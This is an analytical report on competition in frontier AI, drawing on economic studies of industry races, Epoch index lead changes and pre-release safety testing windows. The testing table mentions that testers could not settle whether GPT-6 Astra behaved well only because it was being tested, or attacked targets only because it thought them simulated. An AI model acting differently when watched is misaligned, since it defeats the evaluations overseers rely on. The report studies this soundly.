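Companies in a race can lose a market, far more than the few pounds a player can lose in a laboratory experiment. Economists have studied several industries in which companies or scientists raced each other for years. Some wanted to learn whether rivalry makes people work harder, and others whether it makes their work worse.

### Effort in disk drives, drugs and processors

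*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that hard disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more, even after allowing for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance. In most patent-race models, and in laboratory experiments, competitors that fall behind reduce their effort instead. The disk drive pattern was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, such as among firms that made drives for their own products. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two more studies with results similar to Lerner's, in which challengers had a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a position.

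This fits Reinganum's argument that a leader's new product partly replaces income it already has. In Mitsuru Igami's study of disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998, established firms adopted new technology later than newcomers, despite having strong reasons to preempt them and a large cost advantage. Igami estimated that reluctance to reduce sales of their existing products explains at least 51 percent of the delay. If AI companies behaved the same way, those in second and third place would feel the most pressure to hurry, and a company that had just taken the lead would relax.

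Drug companies seem to pay less attention to each other's spending. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used internal records on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies, covering more than 17 years. If the companies were matching each other's moves, their spending should have risen together. Changes in rivals' spending were not correlated. Spending levels were weakly correlated, but that correlation did not hold up once the analysis included measures of technological opportunity.

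A company's research was also more productive when its rivals' research went well. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's discovery would leave less to find, so Cockburn and Henderson concluded that the companies were learning from each other. They caution that some models of strategic behaviour could produce the same data. Their study covers the search for promising drugs but not clinical trials, where companies test safety. It is still a reason for caution in interpreting AI budgets, because several developers may raise their research spending in the same year after chips become cheaper or a new method works, without reacting to each other.

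Processors for personal computers are a closer match for frontier AI. Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold 95 percent of them, released new products nearly every quarter, and doubled performance about every seven quarters. They also licensed each other's technology, so neither got too far ahead and the technological lead changed hands. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) fitted a mathematical model of the two companies and their customers to data from 1993 to 2004, then used it to simulate hypothetical markets.

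Processors improved 4.2 percent faster in the simulation without AMD. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel on its own would still have had to improve on its old chips to sell new ones. It could also have charged 50 percent more, which would have left consumers $12 billion a year worse off despite the faster progress. The effect on the pace of improvement reverses if buyers care enough about quality and little enough about price, or if enough of them are buying their first computer. The 4.2 percent figure is a poor guide to AI because AI customers mostly pay by the month or by usage, and don't own an old model they can keep running for free.

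The same paper has a more relevant result about companies taking turns in the lead. Goettler and Gordon simulated two equally capable companies with and without spillovers, which help a follower catch up with the leader's technology.

| | With spillovers | Without spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The companies take turns | One company eventually dominates |
| Extra value of being the leader | $75 billion | Over $300 billion |
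| Leader's effort as the follower catches up | Falls | Rises until the follower is one step behind |

The leader's extra profit in any one quarter is similar in both cases, but a company that can regain the lead loses less future profit by giving it up. Goettler and Gordon write that this "reduces the incentive to fight". This is the optimistic hypothesis applied to research effort, with numbers fitted to a real industry.

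However, average progress is slower without spillovers. Once the follower is seven steps behind, it gives up, and the leader then slows down, as in the patent-race models. Regular lead changes make each contest less intense, but they also prevent this slowdown.

### Rushed protein structures

The best evidence on whether racing lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams cannot see each other's progress. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when each team collected its data and submitted its structure, along with objective measures of quality such as the level of detail the experiment captured.

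Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They could not observe how worried each team was about competitors, so they used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how often others would cite its structure, since a promising protein should attract more teams. They then compared proteins around the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those around the 10th.

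Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, an 11 percent reduction in time, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop that large would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

Adjusting for the size of the protein, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the estimated loss by only about 10 percent, so the difficulty of working with promising proteins seems to explain little of it. The same lead scientist's work was also about half a standard deviation worse on promising proteins than on obscure ones, which suggests that the loss doesn't arise only because careless scientists choose the most promising projects.

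The most convincing check uses publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. The table shows how these groups and other scientists each treated more and less promising proteins.

| | Time taken | Quality, in standard deviations |
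|---|---|---|
| University and company scientists | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| Publicly funded mapping groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.3 lower |
| Difference | 4.3 months shorter | 0.4 lower |

If promising proteins are harder in ways the data do not capture, the work of both groups should suffer equally, so the last row isolates the effect of competition. Hill and Stein treat 0.4 as a cautious estimate because the mapping groups may also have felt some competition, in which case the subtraction removes part of that effect.

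Actual races were uncommon. Two teams were working on the same protein at the same time in about 6 percent of the least promising cases and 10 percent of the most promising ones, although these figures may omit rivals who gave up early. Many of the scientists who hurried probably had no close competitor. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers in several fields. Researchers who believed they faced strong competition worked faster and made fewer quality checks. The pessimistic hypothesis predicts a similar effect on safety testing.

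*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though they received less attention. In theory, a reward for second place eases the pressure to rush, but here it did not ease it enough to protect quality.

Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by producing better versions of the same structures. This cost more than it would have for the first team to take its time, because improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or about 19,000 to 55,000 repeat experiments.

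### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Rushing can also happen without a rival. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to decide on new drugs by a deadline, usually six or ten months after an application. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has argued that drugs approved shortly before the deadline are more likely to turn out to be dangerous.

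The FDA pointed out errors in the first version of this work, from 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent (only about 13 drugs) later received the most serious type of safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent (about 11) of 226 other drugs. If four of the 13 were counted by mistake, the first rate would fall to 10 percent. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records also had gaps.

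Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the final discussions, when reviewers settle a drug's warnings and decide how to manage its risks. AI developers face a similar problem if they leave outside testing until a model is nearly finished, because any earlier delay then shortens the tests.

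*Time Enough for Safety*, a rebuttal by Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, argued that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". One plausible alternative is that a drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review and is also more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address such problems by comparing similar drugs, but that works only for differences that appear in the data. The dispute leaves the drug evidence much weaker than the protein evidence, which has a comparison group with different incentives.

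### Security patches and airline safety

Competition can also make companies deal with dangers sooner. Different software products often contain the same security flaw, and the number of affected companies varies from flaw to flaw. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used this variation to study how long companies took to release a patch. It found evidence that patching times depend on the other companies with the same flaw, both direct competitors and companies in other markets.

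Both influences give a company reasons to hurry. Customers can see that a competitor has already fixed the same problem, and attackers can study anyone's patch to learn how to break into unpatched products. In this case, hurrying makes users safer. But patching time is measured only from when someone finds the flaw, so it cannot show whether competition also led companies to release software with more flaws. A company could plausibly release software early and still fix flaws quickly.

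Airlines are a harder test because a later fix can't undo a crash. Until 1978, the US government controlled fares and routes, which limited price competition. Rose recounts in a review of the subject that when these controls ended, people worried that the good safety record of US airlines had depended on them. Accident rates continued to fall, but they had been falling for decades as aircraft improved, and the government kept its safety rules. The trend is reassuring about price competition under a strict safety regulator, but much less so about competition without one.

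Financial trouble may matter more than competition itself. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that among 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, less profitable ones had more accidents and near misses, particularly among the smaller carriers. This is a correlation, and bad management could cause both low profits and accidents. Still, an AI developer whose leads are too short to pay for its research might cut safety staff to save money, even when no competitor is about to release anything.

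A later study by Madsen complicates this. According to Brigham Young University's announcement of the research, 133 US airlines were safest between 1990 and 2007 when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, so an airline 30 percent away from its goal would be about 20 percent less likely to have one.

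A target within easy reach may take up more of managers' attention, and Madsen did not think they were consciously cutting safety to reach it. By analogy, an AI company that narrowly trails the leader might be more tempted to cut corners than one far behind, though airline profits are very different from AI rankings. The result also fits poorly with the idea that poor finances always make companies less safe. The two airline studies may disagree because they used different periods and different measures of financial health.

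### When competition protects quality

Four conditions help explain these results: whether buyers can see quality, whether the seller pays for harm from poor quality, whether someone can fix faults after release, and whether a regulator enforces a minimum standard.

| | Can buyers see quality? | Who bears the harm? | Can faults be fixed later? | Is there an enforced minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
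| Protein structures | Yes, from public scores | Mostly later researchers | Yes, with a new experiment | No |
| New drugs | Hardly, before use | Patients, and partly the maker | Partly, with warnings or withdrawal | Yes |
| Software security | Partly, once a flaw is public | Mostly users | Usually, with a patch | Rarely |
| Airlines | Hardly | Passengers, outsiders and the airline | Not after a crash | Yes |
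| Frontier AI | Capability yes, safety poorly | Users, outsiders and partly the developer | Often for closed models, not for open copies | Little at US federal level |

Races can lower quality even when it is easy to check. Anyone can look up the score of a protein structure, but quality still fell because scientists earned much of their credit for being first. AI buyers have even less information, because published benchmarks let them compare capability but not danger. They notice safeguards that get in their way, such as Fable 5's filters, so competition can reward a developer more reliably for loosening a filter than for making a model safer.

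The second condition depends partly on who gets hurt. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that markets do more to prevent accidents that injure a company's own customers than those that injure outsiders, who have to rely mainly on the law. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. If a developer worth $300 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 30 percent, so it would have little financial reason to prevent the other 70 percent.

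Trout also argues that each frontier AI company has a reason to leave safety research to the others, because it is expensive to start and its results help competitors. An accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the company taking the risk would bear only part of that loss. Trout adds that companies see the race for market share as a matter of survival, which can pull research money away from safety. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that the developers jointly own. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the idea, though the argument about unpayable damages does not depend on that interest.

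AI does best on the third condition, being able to fix a product after release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update it, tighten its filters or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. Being able to fix a product later also gives developers less reason to delay a release. That is fine when the flaw is a wrong answer about tax law, but not when someone could use the model to build a weapon before the developer finds the gap.

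The fourth condition is the weakest for AI in the United States. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no penalties, and the export control directive against Fable 5 was a one-off order rather than a standard that every release has to meet. If Carpenter and colleagues are right about drugs, even a standard can weaken when officials have to apply it under a deadline, so a rule for AI testing would need to specify the tests and give testers enough time to run them.

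The balance probably differs between kinds of fault. For common, visible faults, such as unreliable code or leaked customer data, frontier AI resembles the software market because customers notice, developers can issue a fix, and a competitor that fixes the problem first may win business. For rare, severe harm to outsiders, frontier AI combines problems from several industries. Developers work in partial secrecy and gain from being first, as the protein scientists did, and some of the damage would be as permanent as that of a plane crash, but AI has no equivalent of the aviation regulator to set minimum standards.

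## How often the lead has changed hands since 2023

Public scoreboards rank each new frontier model soon after its release, so developers can see how close their rivals are, which protein scientists could not. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most useful scoreboard for counting lead changes because it puts models from 2023 and 2026 on the same scale.

### How Epoch AI calculates the index

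A score of 40 percent on a hard benchmark can be more impressive than 90 percent on an easy one. To allow for this, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C should achieve a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. If C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

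Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a central estimate and a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing its true value, if the method's assumptions hold. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included, because a benchmark that is far too easy or too hard for a model is little help in measuring its capability.

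Some of the scores come from the developers, who may publish only flattering ones or train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that using Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduces selective reporting but not training for benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index and Google DeepMind researchers helped write it, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, though Epoch AI runs the index independently. A blog post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine how much a point is worth. The index is therefore better for establishing who led, and when, than for measuring the size of the lead.

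### Seven weeks for a model

In July 2026, Epoch AI used the index to measure how long each record-setting model stayed in first place. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. Seventeen models had led since GPT-4, for a median of about seven weeks.

Even GPT-4's long lead depends on a gap of 0.2 points. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo before the end of the year, and its first version scored 126.0 against GPT-4's 126.2. If the estimates had been reversed, GPT-4 would have lost first place to GPT-4 Turbo before any competitor passed it, but OpenAI's lead as a company would have been just as long.

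### Twelve weeks or more for a company

The next table counts only lead changes between companies. It uses scores and dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026, and adds two later changes. The chance that the new leader was really better is a rough estimate that treats each model's score range as a bell curve and assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated.

| Date | New leader | Points ahead of the old leader | Chance it was really better | Days the company led |
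|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI (GPT-4) | – | – | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.3 | 54% | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.1 | 66% | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.2 | 73% | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI (o1-mini) | 6.6 | Over 99% | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.0 | 88% | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI (o3) | 2.4 | 92% | 216 |
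| 18 November 2025 | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2.8 | 96% | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 2.0 | 88% | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | 0.8 | 61% | 86 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | 2 | – | 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 5 | – | – |

The lead passed from one company to another nine times up to 9 June 2026, and OpenAI held it for 1,020 of 1,183 days, or 86 percent. The median company lead lasted 84 days. By 9 November the number of changes had risen to eleven and OpenAI's share had fallen to 81 percent. Over that longer period, Anthropic led for 210 days and Google for 39.

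The lead changed hands eleven times. OpenAI lost it six times and regained it five times, so the lead never passed directly between two other developers. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers never held it.

Lead changes were unusually frequent in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September, as 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a day later. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164, so Fable 5.1 led for about a day. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Voss (2026) in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put it at 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are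 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A tie does not count as a lead change, so the total stays at eleven.

### How little it takes to be first

Epoch AI counts any rise in the central estimate as a lead change. In eight of the nine company-level changes up to June 2026, the ranges of the old and new leaders overlap. The exception is o1-mini, one of the first models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Even with overlapping ranges, Gemini 3 Pro was about 96 percent likely to be better than GPT-5 Pro, but the probability that Claude 3 Opus was better than GPT-4 was close to 50 percent.

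Fable 5's lead is not much more certain, and it appears in only one of Epoch AI's two tables. In the July data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September data, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7, a relative shift of about one point. Epoch AI recalculates all scores together when it adds models or benchmarks, so old results can change. If the July order is right, OpenAI kept first place all summer, and Anthropic led for about one day in September instead of 86 days from June.

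The length of each lead also depends on the release dates used. In July, Epoch AI gave o1 a lead of 98 days. The September table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro's release six days later, which extends o1's lead to 104 days and shortens Google's first lead from 22 days to 16. For part of June, customers could not use the top model on the list, Fable 5, because Anthropic had suspended access. Counting only available models would return the lead to OpenAI until Anthropic restored access.

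Scores from different months are especially hard to compare because a model's score can change after it is first published. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported the model's first score, which was almost three points below its September score. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 in about two months. The ranking stays the same if rival models' scores rise equally, but both increases are larger than the median margin by which a new company took the lead, which was 2.0 points up to June.

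Users may not notice a margin of 2.0 points. On a benchmark where the old leader scores 50 percent, the new leader would score 54 percent if the slope matched WeirdML's and 60 percent if it matched ARC-AGI's.

### Other rankings, other leaders

The lead in software engineering did not change hands in September 2026. On Lee's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a competing general index, scored Astra level with OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Fable 5.1. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from eleven specialist fields but called it bad at software engineering.

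Safeguards can also lower a model's ranking. Fable 5's filters block some harmless test questions. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators can either pass a blocked question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or mark it as a failure. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have solved 60 percent of those tasks without its filters and Opus 4.8 solves 50 percent, using Opus would lower the overall score by 0.8 percentage points, while marking every blocked task as a failure would lower it by 4.8. In a close race, marking blocked tasks as failures could give a developer a reason unrelated to customers to loosen its filters.

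Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, measures popularity more directly. Users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the website turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A 10-point advantage means users prefer the leader's answer about 51.4 percent of the time.

The top places on Arena can change faster than those on the ECI. In one week of November 2024, Google drew level with OpenAI at the top of Arena, OpenAI moved ahead again with a new version of GPT-4o, and Google drew level again a day later. On the ECI, that version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, seven points below o1-mini, which led continuously from September to December. Users may have had good reasons to like the new GPT-4o, such as clearer or friendlier answers, but these qualities can win votes without making a model better at solving hard problems.

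Developers can also influence their Arena ratings by testing many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tried 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good. With ten such variants and random errors of about 10 points each, the highest rating would be 15 points too high on average. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which developers can use to tune models to voters' tastes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer, and Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

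The two kinds of ranking can differ widely, as they did for Llama 4. An experimental version of its Maverick model reached second place on Arena in April 2025, but the version Meta released to the public scored 133 on the ECI, more than 11 points behind the leader. Someone relying on Arena could have concluded that Meta was about to take the lead.

### A new chance every two or three months

How soon a company can retake first place depends on how often it improves its best model. The figures below come from Epoch AI's September table and leave out releases that scored lower than an earlier model from the same company.

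| Company | Models that beat its own record, January 2025 to August 2026 | Median time since its previous record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 57 days |
| Anthropic | 9 | 70 days |
| Google | 6 | 81 days |

Anthropic has sped up the most. Its records were about four months apart in 2024. Developers now improve their best models about as often as the top model changes, so a company that loses first place usually has another model coming that could retake it.

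Quick comebacks are weak evidence of panic. If a competitor overtook OpenAI at a random moment in this period, the wait for OpenAI's next record would average about five weeks, even if the company didn't change its plans. OpenAI returned to first place after 16 days in April 2025 and after 23 days that December. Both waits were shorter than average, but two cases are too few to show whether OpenAI rushed the releases or the timing was chance. Only evidence about the individual release decisions could show that.

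OpenAI's comeback took much longer in the summer of 2026. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, a month after Fable 5, but the model scored 161.1 and did not beat even GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's next record came with GPT-6 Astra, 133 days after GPT-5.5 Pro. Frequent releases therefore do not guarantee a company a turn in the lead.

### Leads that the public cannot see

Public rankings mostly leave out unreleased models, and Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks only on models it has access to. The rankings can therefore show the wrong leader when a developer has finished a model but not yet released it.

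Google's first lead may have existed only among released models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place between those dates, with a score 2.4 points below o3's. If the December version of o3 was as capable as the released one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was not ahead of OpenAI's best model. The two versions were not identical, so this is uncertain.

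Fable 5.1 held first place for one day, until OpenAI launched Astra. 李 reports that OpenAI published results from Astra's cybersecurity tests two days before that launch, so OpenAI already had the stronger model when Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

Anthropic probably ranked higher earlier in 2026 than its public position showed, when its partners were already using the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). METR also tested the model early, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Epoch AI's July data list an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. If it was as capable as Fable 5, it would have beaten both OpenAI models that led the public index in April, and Anthropic's lead would have begun about two months before the table's date of 9 June. However, OpenAI may have had a better unreleased model by then.

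These cases give a rough estimate of the gap between internal and public models. Judged by its later public score, o3 was 4.4 ECI points ahead of the best public model when OpenAI announced it. With Fable 5's score as a proxy, Mythos Preview was 3.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, the public leader at the start of April. Each gap is larger than the public margin in eight of the nine changes of lead between companies up to June 2026. Both gaps are inferred, because nobody has published an ECI score for either model as it stood at the time.

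Anthropic knows more about its own position because it maintains a private version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. It can compare an unreleased model with its competitors' public models, but not with their unreleased ones. Scores from the private index cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

Staggered release dates can make the public lead change hands even when neither developer is ahead internally. Suppose two developers have equally capable internal models that improve by 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since September 2024. Each releases its latest model every eight weeks, four weeks after the other. Every release then beats the competitor's last one by 1.1 points, so the public lead changes hands 13 times a year. Both developers might feel pressure from customers and investors, who see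 only the public ranking.

### From one usual leader to two

The Decoder took the short leads since GPT-4 as a sign that competition had become much fiercer. Most of that increase in competition happened at once, in early 2024. The next table includes the autumn 2026 releases.

| Year | Changes of leading model | Changes of leading company | Median lead of models that took first place that year |
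|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 4 | 62 days |
| 2025 | 7 | 4 | 55 days |
| 2026, to 9 November | 7 | 3 | 48 days |

Models have held first place for slightly less time each year, though six or seven leads a year are too few to establish a trend. Companies have not begun overtaking each other more often. Leapfrogging is frequent in the sense that a different company takes first place three or four times a year, usually by a small margin, but the record does not show several companies regularly taking turns. For most of the period, OpenAI led and challengers displaced it only briefly.

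That may have changed in June 2026. Anthropic's 86-day lead and OpenAI's 67-day lead are much closer in length than any other two consecutive leads since September 2024, and the two companies were roughly tied by mid-November. But Anthropic's lead appears only in the September version of the index, and Google led two other rankings in November.

The leading model has changed 20 times since 2024. In nine of those changes, a company replaced its own best model, so nearly half of the new records did not come from a competitor taking the lead.

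## How long models are tested before release

If being overtaken makes a developer rush, it should spend less time testing its models after a rival takes first place. Developers publish some of the dates needed to check this in system cards, the documents on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release, and outside testers publish others in their own reports.

### From six months to less than a week

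On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported testers' concerns that OpenAI was rushing out its models. According to Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person testing o3 at the time called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". OpenAI released o3 five days after the article appeared.

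The longer testing period made a difference. TechBriefly (2025) reports that GPT-4's testers discovered some of its concerning capabilities only after two months of work. They may have needed that long partly because the first testers had to invent methods that later ones could reuse.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The article also quoted a former employee who objected that OpenAI often had people test an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were "basically identical".

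Even small differences between versions can use up much of a short testing window, as happened with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. According to its published log, METR received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second version was final, but warned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

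### The windows on record

The table lists the published figures. miclchen collected most of those up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model to help and spot-checking the result. The Claude figures come only from that list, so they are less certain than the others. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute. A dash means the source gives no answer.

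| Model and release | Tester | Time for testing | Version tested | What testers could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 6 months | – | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 10 weeks | Several, from different stages of training | – |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – | The upper limit of its abilities |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier | – |
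| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly 1 week | – | – |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Earlier | What a more thorough test would find |
| o3, April 2025 | Some other testers | Under a week | – | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Under a week each | Early (UK AISI) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Early, then final | An exact comparison of the software used to run it as an agent |
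| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Under 12 days | Two pre-release versions | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions | – |
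| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | – | Final | A reliable measure of its abilities |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Near-final | Whether good behaviour in tests is evidence of alignment |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | – | – | Whether it attacked targets only because it thought they were simulated |

Sources measure testing time differently. METR received o1-preview nine days before its release but tested it for only six days. For o3, METR counts three weeks, while OpenAI counts 15 days in its system card. Some o3 testers had three weeks and others had less than one week, so no single number describes how long OpenAI tested the model.

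The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most types of serious risk. In the table, only the windows for GPT-4 and GPT-4o were that long. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release but spent only three weeks evaluating it. The table also omits many models whose developers never said how long outside testers had, and those windows may have been longer or shorter.

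In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model, with a cap on usage. In January, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) had described the same combination of little time, limited access and limited information. Astra's three days in September fit these accounts, but the testers who spoke to Axios did not say which developers had cut their time.

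### Do windows shrink after a lead change?

METR's tests of OpenAI models allow the fairest comparison, because the tester and the developer stay the same. The next table shows how many days passed between METR's first access to each model and its release, and which developer was ahead on the ECI.

| Model | Days from METR's first access to release | OpenAI's position at release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 15 | Behind Anthropic for 84 days |
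| o1-preview | 9 | Behind Anthropic for 84 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 | In first place |
| o3 | About 21 | Behind Google for 16 days |
| GPT-5 | 28 | In first place |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 15 | Behind Google for 1 day |

METR's testing window averaged 15 days for models OpenAI released while it was behind and 17.5 days for those it released while ahead. Six models are too few for that difference to be meaningful. OpenAI was ahead when it released both the model with the shortest window and the one with the longest. METR's windows also did not shrink steadily after 2024, contrary to the impression given by comparing GPT-4 with o3.

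Testing time for Anthropic's models does not follow lead changes either. UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5, which came out six days after Google took first place, but only three working days with Opus 4.6, which came out eight weeks after the last company-level lead change. UK AISI started testing Opus 4.5 five days before Google's launch, and METR sent OpenAI its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max four days before it. The launch can't have caused the late start in either case, although Anthropic and OpenAI may have expected it.

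The case that OpenAI rushed testing is stronger for o3. METR gained access around 26 March 2025, within a week of Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any tester who started less than a week before o3's release did so after Google had led for more than a week. However, OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so outsiders could have started testing an early version much sooner. Late access may therefore have been due to poor planning as much as haste.

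The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the sources' explanation that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. Two of the three have never held first place on the ECI. If the sources are right, OpenAI was responding to competition in general, including from companies that had not overtaken it.

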